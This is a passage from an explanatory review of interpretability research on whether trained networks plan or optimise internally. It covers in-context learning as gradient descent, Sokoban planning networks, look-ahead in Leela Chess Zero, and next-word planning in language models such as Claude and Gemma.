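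Shen and colleagues' most interesting argument is that gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, while a language model's answers can change when someone shuffles the examples in its prompt. They confirmed this change in LLaMa-7B with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. This sensitivity to order also counts against exact Bayesian inference on independent examples, since Wakayama and Suzuki show that the optimal prediction does not depend on the order of such examples. However, sentences in ordinary text are not independent, so order may be useful evidence for a model trained on text. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence with gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

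*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) came closer to real models than earlier work by studying classification with softmax attention, the standard kind in language models. It showed that one layer can carry out a step of a more flexible form of gradient descent, with a step size that adapts to how many examples lie near the new input. A trained layer behaved very similarly, but the study used only a single layer and an artificial task.

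Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models, including GPT-4o-mini, with simple classifiers trained on the examples in the models' prompts. On average, the models agreed slightly more with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar examples, than with logistic regression, which stood in for gradient descent. But this held only when the examples were relevant to the question. On a film-review task with ten examples, GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time, while the classifiers were right 72–73% of the time, probably because it had already learned a lot about film reviews in training.

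The two explanations overlap, so this isn't evidence against gradient descent. In Dragutinović and colleagues' formula, the layer averages the labels of the examples and gives the closest ones the most weight. This is both one step of gradient descent and a weighted vote among neighbours. Even someone who knew all the layer's parameters couldn't show that only one description is right.

### Would internal gradient descent be an optimiser?

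Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers, but whether they meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how much the network does. A single linear attention layer takes one fixed step without calculating the squared error or comparing two slopes, so it is hard to see where it searches or represents an objective. A deep network that keeps a provisional slope and improves it layer by layer fits the definition better, although a network that calculates the least-squares slope directly would give the same final answer without any search.

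An intervention could help to distinguish gradient descent from direct calculation. Suppose the examples fit a slope of 2, and halfway through the network a researcher changes the internal activity so that it represents a slope of 5 for both the examples and the new input. If the later layers run gradient descent, they should move the slope back towards 2. A network that calculates the answer directly may have no provisional slope to change.

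If a network did pass this test, its internal objective would be to fit the examples in its prompt. Given examples with a slope of −2, it would make predictions with a slope of −2, even if those examples were false. A network can therefore contain a real optimiser whose objective covers only the current prompt, and finding one would reveal very little about the objective of a larger system built from such networks.

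## Can a network learn to plan when no planner was built in?

Several research groups have used Sokoban to test whether training can produce a network that plans. In this puzzle, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box in a corner is stuck, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Even a box on a target can be a mistake if it blocks the way for the others. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight board.

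### A network that benefits from extra time

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels by trial and error. The network received rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step. The researchers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search program. Its memory has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and carries its memory over to the next move.

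After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. Three other networks with structures designed for planning solved between 56% and 84%. But a large network with no recurrence solved 96%, so a high score is weak evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave its network more time to compute but no new information. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve. A look-up table would gain nothing from waiting, so the first network must have been calculating something step by step.

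That calculation need not be a plan. A network that adds a column of numbers also needs more steps for a longer column, but it never compares options. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proves that on some tasks, policies with too little computation match the best policy throughout training and then fail on infinitely many longer versions. In the paper's experiments, recurrent networks trained on short tasks generally did better on longer ones than standard networks with up to five times as many parameters. Extra computation can therefore help a policy generalise, whether or not the policy uses it to plan.

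Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their copy of the network had learned on its own to gain time. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

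Waiting helps because the network otherwise acts too soon. In levels that it could solve only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. All this suggests that the network uses the time to work out a longer solution before it does something irreversible, but we would have to examine its internal activity to see what it is working out.

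### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan in the memory of a network of the same design (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They trained two kinds of probe. For each square of the board, one predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". Each probe's input is only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, so it has 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five possible predictions. Probes given the picture of the board instead did far worse, so the original probes were not simply working out the route themselves. Adding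 the neighbouring squares' numbers to the original probes' input made little difference. The network therefore seems to store each part of the route at the square where it will happen.

If we draw the predictions for all the squares as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was impossible, then changed to a longer one. In another, the network switched the target for one of the boxes. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows predicted what the agent later did more and more accurately.

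The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it saves work. If a box is twelve pushes from its target and a route grows by one square per round, building the route takes twelve rounds from one end but six from both. The saving is larger for a program that lists every route separately. With three choices at each step, a ten-step search from one end covers 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, whereas two five-step searches cover 2 × 3⁵ = 486. The Sokoban network also extends routes for several boxes at once. At this point, however, the evidence for bidirectional search consisted of examples that the researchers had picked out and described.

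### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without any edits, the agent takes the short route. They edited the network's activity to represent "never" on squares along the short route, and added an arrow pointing to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of about the same size using random probes.

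| Route edited | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits varied a lot, but the trained edits did better in every layer. The researchers had marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, the arrows further along the route also changed, as one would expect if the edit had changed a plan and not just the next move.

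These were simple, handmade levels. On difficult ones, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect single moves with a more precise kind of edit. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the new push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Editing the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the looser measure. The boxes' planned routes therefore seem to matter most, and the agent goes wherever it has to stand to push them. If they stopped editing partway through a bad route, the network usually found a better one and followed it.

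The probes worked because Bush and colleagues guessed correctly what to look for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the trained network and asked them whether it plans, without telling them the original results. (Chung also worked on the original study.) On average, the teams rediscovered 76% of the original findings. They did better at probing than at intervening, and they missed the bidirectional planning. The original paper may have been in the language models' training data, but other research systems built on the same models found at most 19%, so memory alone doesn't explain the result. Du and Chung think those systems did badly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. A researcher who finds no plan in a network may also have probed for the wrong things.

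### How the routes grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the network's weights to find out how it builds the routes. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each storing one number per square. The researchers identified 59 as path channels, which hold the planned movements of boxes and the agent. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares where the agent will push a box to the right. Separate long-term channels store later moves, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and later push another down across it.

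When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the information that the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. It solved only 10.5% fewer when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Removing the information from 37 randomly chosen path channels still led to 41.3% fewer levels solved, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network extends its routes with kernels, small blocks of weights that calculate a square's new activity from the activity of the squares around it. The same kernels apply to every square on the board. Some start a route at each box and each target. Others continue a route in a straight line, forward or backward, and weaker ones make it turn, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Walls and targets send negative signals that stop the route. Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernels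 a transition model, because they encode which square a box will reach if the agent pushes it in a given direction.

If a route runs into a dead end, the negative signal from the wall spreads back along it and weakens it as far back as the last fork, where another direction can take over. When the researchers reversed the sign of this signal at the wall in one level, the network failed to backtrack and tried to continue the route through the wall.

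When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other. Suppose the activity for "down" is 0.6 and for "right" 0.5, and each falls by half of the other's value every round. After one round they are 0.35 and 0.2, after two they are 0.25 and 0.025, and in the third "right" falls below zero. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this winner-takes-all mechanism in a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other. When they set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

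Their account also suggested a way to improve the network, which could solve winding corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones however much time it had. Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend routes 1.2 times as strong, and the network then solved corridors on boards of up to 25 by 25. This is particularly convincing evidence for their account, because they used it to predict how to correct the failure.

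### Does the network meet the strict definition?

Explicit optimisation requires alternatives, a score and a represented objective. The network does generate alternatives, since both routes are active at once in the level with two equally good ones. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no competing plans and no probe that could read a plan's value, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. The later evidence is stronger because it comes from the weights. But the alternatives are pieces of routes for individual boxes. A conventional search program would compare whole positions, while this network has no unified representation of how the whole board would look after a series of moves.

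The strength of a route's activity works as its score. Dead ends lower the score, and the network chooses the direction with the strongest activity. It calculates the scores afresh for each level, whereas the distance map in the three-by-three grid stores them. The scores don't depend on a route's length, even though training penalised every step. The network still prefers short routes because, as in breadth-first search, it chooses the first route that connects to the target.

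The objective is harder to locate. Some channels mark the targets, and the kernels start and stop routes at them. This produces plans that bring boxes to targets, but the researchers describe no separate test of whether a plan solves the level. The Sokoban network's goal seems to be spread across many of the weights that also build the routes, whereas the grid's search program has a single goal test.

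Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and an agentic one, unlike transformers that only fit a regression line. They point to its planning process and to the path activity, which they regard as a learned value function. Their conclusion is reasonable if scoring routes counts as representing an objective. If the objective has to be separate from the routes it scores, the network is a borderline case. Their explanation is also incomplete, because they could not label 21 of the channels, some of which seem to matter on harder levels.

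### Beyond Sokoban

The network's design helped it learn to plan, although nobody built a planner into it. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it can extend a route from square to square because it applies the same weights at every square. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network with no recurrence. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

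In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents in a less tidy environment called ForageWorld. An agent must find food and water and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, but it sees only a nearby patch. Its network is an ordinary recurrent one with no map-like memory. Trained agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. The researchers could use the network's activity to predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, which they take as support for long-range planning.

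This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. The researchers had trained the network to report its current position as an additional task, and without that task the predictions were no better than chance. A probe could also make a fair guess about an agent's later position from its current one, even if the network had no plan. For example, an agent at the eastern edge can't go any further east. Simmons-Edler and colleagues base their case on such predictions and on the agents' behaviour. A stronger test would be to edit the activity that encodes a future position and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

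## Does look-ahead inside a chess network decide its moves?

Researchers have edited the traces of future moves inside a much stronger system, the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela combines a neural network with an external search program. The network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which forecasts the result of the game. The search program uses both to explore possible continuations. It visits a move more often if the move has a high policy probability or leads to positions with high values, and Leela then plays the move with the most visits.

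Leela plays against itself to produce training data. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) that the policy learns to predict each move's share of the search's visits. If the search makes 800 visits and spends 600 on a bishop move, 150 on a knight move and 50 on a pawn move, the targets are 75%, 19% and 6%. Training therefore pushes the network to predict, in a single pass, the result of the search.

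Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search adds to Leela's playing strength. In their tournament, Leela's policy had a rating of 2292 on its own and 2858 with a short search. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, this gap means that the policy alone would score about 4% against the version with search. The policy alone is still a very strong player, and there are two ways to explain this. The network may look ahead within its fifteen layers, in a compressed version of the search. Or it may rely on stored judgement (amortised optimisation), recognising the kinds of moves that searches tend to favour without considering what happens next. The training targets would be the same in both cases.

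### Traces of future moves

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported the first evidence of look-ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the policy without the external search. The network's design helped them because it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. This kind of network calculates a move's score from the squares where the piece starts and lands, as Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on their squares.

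"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the chess network Leela on positions where looking ahead would help. It starts with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move. It discards the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself could not, which leaves about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

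For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela would choose another move but the weaker network's output would hardly change. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activity on one square, in one layer, with its activity from the altered board. Doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of 61 other squares averaged only 0.55. In the example, the network's activity on h4 affects whether it plays the knight move, even though no rook has moved there yet.

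The researchers then studied how information moves between squares. Leela has 360 attention heads, and each calculates 4,096 numbers that control the flow between every pair of squares, for a total of about 1.5 million. In one head, the largest number often connected the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that one number to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

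Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from the square where that piece would land. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network computes what the piece could do from there. A probe also identified the third move's square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

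Together, these interventions are strong evidence that Leela uses information about a future move to choose its current one. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. Their puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, as in the example, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%.

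### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, but even for the seventh they were more accurate than on an untrained network. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also seemed to carry information back from the fifth move. It responded most when the player moved to a square, the opponent replied on the same square, and the player then moved to a different one, whether this pattern began at the first move or the third.

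A general procedure for following a line of play might work like this, but so might a detector for sacrifices. In puzzles where the first three moves landed on three different squares, no single attention head mattered much. In puzzles that did not end in checkmate, a different head was more important. Leela therefore seems to have several specialised mechanisms for looking ahead.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the activity on the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This would be expected if Leela compares the two. However, the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so making one move look worse raises the probabilities of the others. A network that recognised two attacking patterns independently would respond the same way. Cruz accepts that the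 experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions lost in the final layers

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so the look-ahead they studied always agreed with the final move. Sandmann and colleagues looked for positions where the look-ahead and the final move disagree. For each layer, they worked out which move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a capture, then to a check and then to a quiet rook move. The network preferred the winning knight sacrifice only in its final output.

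In many other puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only puzzles where the network found the rest of the winning line when given the earlier moves. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice and 46% lead to checkmate. In 68% of these puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead.

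Look-ahead still seems to work normally in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and found the same patterns, though their interventions had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the correct move's probability is already low in a forgotten puzzle and has less room to fall. Probes identified the third move's square up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the single attention number again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

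They then took the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the network's top move one layer before the end. Zeroing the same number displaced that move in 30% of these puzzles, so look-ahead had helped to produce those solutions before the network dropped them.

To find out why it drops them, Sandmann and colleagues measured how cautious each layer's preferred moves were. They used an older version of Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, which scores factors such as king safety and threats separately. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that reduces it by 40, its average preference for king safety is (0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 40) = +2. By this measure, early and middle layers favoured attack, while late layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

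Sandmann and colleagues then used ordinary positions to calculate which change to the network's activity would most reduce its emphasis on the opponent's threats. When they made this change just before the final layer, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had got wrong and failed 129 that it had got right. Random changes helped much less.

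This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play suppresses many of the solutions. But with the same change, the network solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer, so the change does more than restore lost solutions. Most of the winning moves in forgotten puzzles are aggressive, and a network pushed towards aggression would find some of them without look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the preference.

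Leela learns to imitate a search rather than to solve puzzles, but that search also favours the solutions to the forgotten puzzles. When run on them, it spent 93% of its visits on the correct move, so training would have rewarded the solutions if these positions had come up. They most likely never did, and caution is usually sensible in ordinary games. Although most of the solutions disappear in the final layer, that layer raises the network's tournament rating from 1670 to 2268.

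### From mechanism to behaviour

Optimal behaviour does not prove that a system contains an optimiser. The forgotten puzzles show that containing one does not guarantee optimal behaviour either, because a network can contain a working algorithm and still output a different move from the one the algorithm finds.

A chess network can look ahead perfectly and still play a different move, because many parts of the network contribute to each output. Suppose there are only two moves, and each move's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Before the final layer, a sacrifice has a score of 3 because of look-ahead and a quiet move has a score of 2, so the sacrifice has a probability of 73%. If the final layer adds 2 to the quiet move's score, the sacrifice's probability falls to 27% and the network plays the quiet move. To predict the network's move, a researcher needs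 to know what else affects the scores and when it outweighs the look-ahead.

Interventions can show that an algorithm affects a network's output, but the effect may be too small to determine that output. In Sokoban, editing the agent's planned route usually changed where the agent went, so a learned plan can largely determine behaviour. Researchers have to measure the size of the effect for each network and, because it varies between kinds of position in Leela, for different kinds of position.

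The forgotten puzzles also make it harder to call Leela's policy an explicit optimiser, which is a system that selects the option with the best score. For each puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move. A simple program that compared these two values and picked the higher one would therefore have chosen correctly almost every time. The policy may contain a process that evaluates future moves, but the whole network does not reliably select moves by that evaluation.

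### A checkmate in second place

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a simpler failure in a newer Leela network. They broke its activity down into "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as one of the player's own pawns. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network ranks this move second, but if the researchers remove White's pawn on g2, it becomes the clear favourite. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn has almost the same effect:

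| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn takes knight on g7 (check) | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes pawn on h7 (checkmate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Queen takes on d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The network does use facts that make the queen move checkmate. White's bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7, and when Lin and colleagues blocked some of the information passing between these squares, the move's probability fell to 23.4%. Black's rook does not defend h7, and when they edited the network's activity so that h7 appeared to be defended, the probability fell to 9.3%.

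The g2 pawn should make no difference to the checkmate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the queen, which starts on h3, look well protected, so the network is less likely to move the queen. This may be part of the explanation, but directly changing a feature related to the queen's protection raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the jump to over 90% must come from something else.

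A program that checked every move for immediate checkmate would never make this mistake, so the network does not reliably look even one move ahead. This is a single position, but Lin and colleagues also compared the network's top two moves across many positions. The two moves typically shared only about 13 of the 100 features that most influenced each one. The network therefore seems to evaluate its candidate moves largely separately and in parallel. This is compatible with either comparing alternatives or having a stored judgement about each move.

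### Chess from shuffled starting positions

Ruoss and colleagues trained their own network to see how much of a search program's skill it could store. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. When it plays, it predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. Like the distance map in the three-by-three grid, it makes a one-step comparison between learned values.

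In fast games on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It can't have memorised the answers, because new games quickly reach positions that were not in its training data. It solved 95.4% of test puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions had appeared in training. If the network relies on stored judgement, that judgement generalises very well. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network is similar to Leela in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too.

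Some of the network's weaknesses suggest that it doesn't look ahead reliably. Experienced players who reviewed its games found that it usually lost to programs because of a single tactical blunder. It also sometimes fails to finish a winning game. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, so the network can't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, and it may switch between ways of winning until the game ends in a draw.

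Chess960 offers a more direct test. It shuffles the pieces on each player's back row but otherwise keeps almost the same rules, so a conventional search program can play it without retraining. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, state that the 270-million-parameter network's performance collapses in Chess960, but they report no games. Ruoss and colleagues found a large drop but tested only their smallest network, which has 9 million parameters.

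Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a network of the larger size. They trained a new one on almost the same positions, to predict Stockfish's best move directly. The results depended on the opponents:

| Network | Opponents | Standard rating | Chess960 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | Mostly programs on Lichess | 2054 | 1539 |
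| Mészáros and colleagues, 270 million parameters | Weakened versions of Stockfish | 88 | −110 |
| Mészáros and colleagues, 270 million parameters | People and programs on Lichess | 1550 | 1571 |

The ratings against Stockfish are relative to the average player in each tournament, so they are not comparable with Lichess ratings. The network came third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Missing opening knowledge can't fully explain the lower place in Chess960, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in those games.

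If the network ran a general search and could judge any position well, shuffling the pieces would have little effect on its play. The drop against Stockfish is therefore good evidence that the network's play depends on patterns from standard chess. But this doesn't rule out look-ahead. A network could use familiar patterns to choose which lines to follow and to score the positions they lead to, and it would do both less accurately after a shuffle. Repeating the patching experiments on Chess960 positions would help test whether look-ahead itself depends on familiar positions. If the squares of future moves mattered much less there, that would suggest it does.

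Lomasov and colleagues looked inside the 270-million-parameter network by training probes to recognise strategic ideas, such as a well-placed knight, in standard positions. They then tested the probes on Chess960 positions. Accuracy for the knight fell from 84% to 72%, which they take as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, the probes themselves may have relied on details of standard positions. When the researchers trained and tested probes on a mixture of standard and Chess960 positions, accuracy was 82%.

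The drop in playing strength may have other causes. These networks' input includes each side's castling rights, which in standard chess always mean that the king and a rook are on their original squares. In Chess960 the same symbols can appear with the king and rook elsewhere, so the network may process them incorrectly. Ratings also depend on how well the opponents play Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns too, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position. People would then get weaker along with the network, which could explain why its Lichess rating did not fall.

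## Do language models plan ahead or choose one word at a time?

Leela's network chooses a whole chess move in a single pass. A language model needs many passes to write a sentence, because each pass produces only one token (a word or part of a word), which then becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model could therefore start a sentence without computing anything about how it will end. Training might seem to encourage this, because it scores the model only on how well it predicts the next token of existing text.

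Guessing a later word sometimes helps a model predict the next one. For example, suppose a rhyming couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense. A poet who wants to end on "rabbit" has to prepare for it, perhaps by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppose that after "His hunger was", the next word is "like" in 50% of lines that end with an animal and 10% of other lines. A model that expects the line to end in "rabbit" can give "like" a probability close to 50%, while a model with no idea of the ending has to give it a lower probability, and training penalises that model more when "like" comes next.

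Training can therefore reward planning without requiring it. A model might learn that "like" often comes next in couplets about hunger, and predict it equally well without representing "rabbit".

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude, a language model developed by Anthropic, sometimes plans ahead when writing such lines. Researchers at Anthropic had initially guessed that it wrote them word by word, without much forethought. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of it out of 30 million features, including ones for particular words, and used the copy to trace which features influenced which. They then tested the results by editing the activity of Claude itself.

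In the carrot couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, which then activated the features for these two words. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" made Claude likely to end the line with "green", but only if the researchers made the edit at the line break.

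The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", and suppressing them led Claude to choose a word that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude would normally have ended the next line with "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

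The suppression experiment is strong evidence that Claude used a plan in the carrot couplet. Adding words instead shows that Claude can follow a plan someone else inserts. Claude may not always make a plan of its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their copy of the model may have missed some. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

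Even in the carrot couplet, it isn't clear that Claude searches. It has two candidates and ends up with one, but the experiments don't show that it works out the line each candidate would lead to and compares the results. It may settle on "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot.

### The same poem without a plan

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this kind of evidence into a general test. For a feature to count as part of a plan, it must promote a word that the model will write later. Suppressing it must also have three effects:

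- The next word changes.
- At least one word between the next word and the planned word changes.
- The planned word no longer appears.

If a feature promotes a word but affects the output only just before that word, Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features passed the test. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion, such as "had to grab". Together they favoured "habit", but the features that promoted this word had no effect until the last step. When Claude can't use "rabbit", it also ends its line with "habit", but it plans that ending before it begins the line. A reader who saw only the two poems couldn't tell which model had planned.

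The negative result for Gemma is less certain than the positive one for Claude. The test can detect a plan only if one of the features represents it, and the researchers examined only enough features to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction. Still, they found plans in Gemma with the same method when they gave it programming problems.

In one of these problems, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Gemma's program began with the name of the list, "digits", and then sorted it. A feature for "sort" was active before Gemma wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, Gemma began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list and failed all the tests. On other problems Gemma improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one word to the next. We therefore can't describe a model as a planner or an improviser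 in general.

Another example from Nainani and colleagues suggests the test may be too easy to pass. Gemma had to calculate tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), and used the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. They traced a plan to write the "2" in this formula back to the word "find" in the problem statement. But language models process text from left to right. If the statement asked Gemma to "find" a tetrahedral number, the model had not yet reached the word "tetrahedral" when it processed "find", so it could hardly have been planning to use the formula. Suppressing a feature that early may disrupt the program in some other way.

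Nainani and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemma, a base version and one with additional training to follow instructions. The base version did equally well on problems that the instruction-trained version solved by improvising, but worse on problems that involved planning. The base version still planned to some extent, so the additional training seems to have improved an existing ability rather than created a new one.

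### Planning in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether planning becomes more common as models grow. (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.) They count a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and this causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" before the name whatever the capital was.

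Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task tests whether a model can choose correctly between "a" and "an". "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models from Alibaba, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All five were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a". This is weak evidence of planning, since a model that always writes "a" would be right every time. When the answer was "an", only the largest model was right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

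The models' internal activity fits this pattern. When the largest model wrote "an" correctly, features for the planned word, such as "accountant", were active. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but did much better when the researchers made the planning features five times as strong. These smaller models therefore have the beginnings of a planning mechanism, but it is usually too weak to overcome their tendency to write "a".

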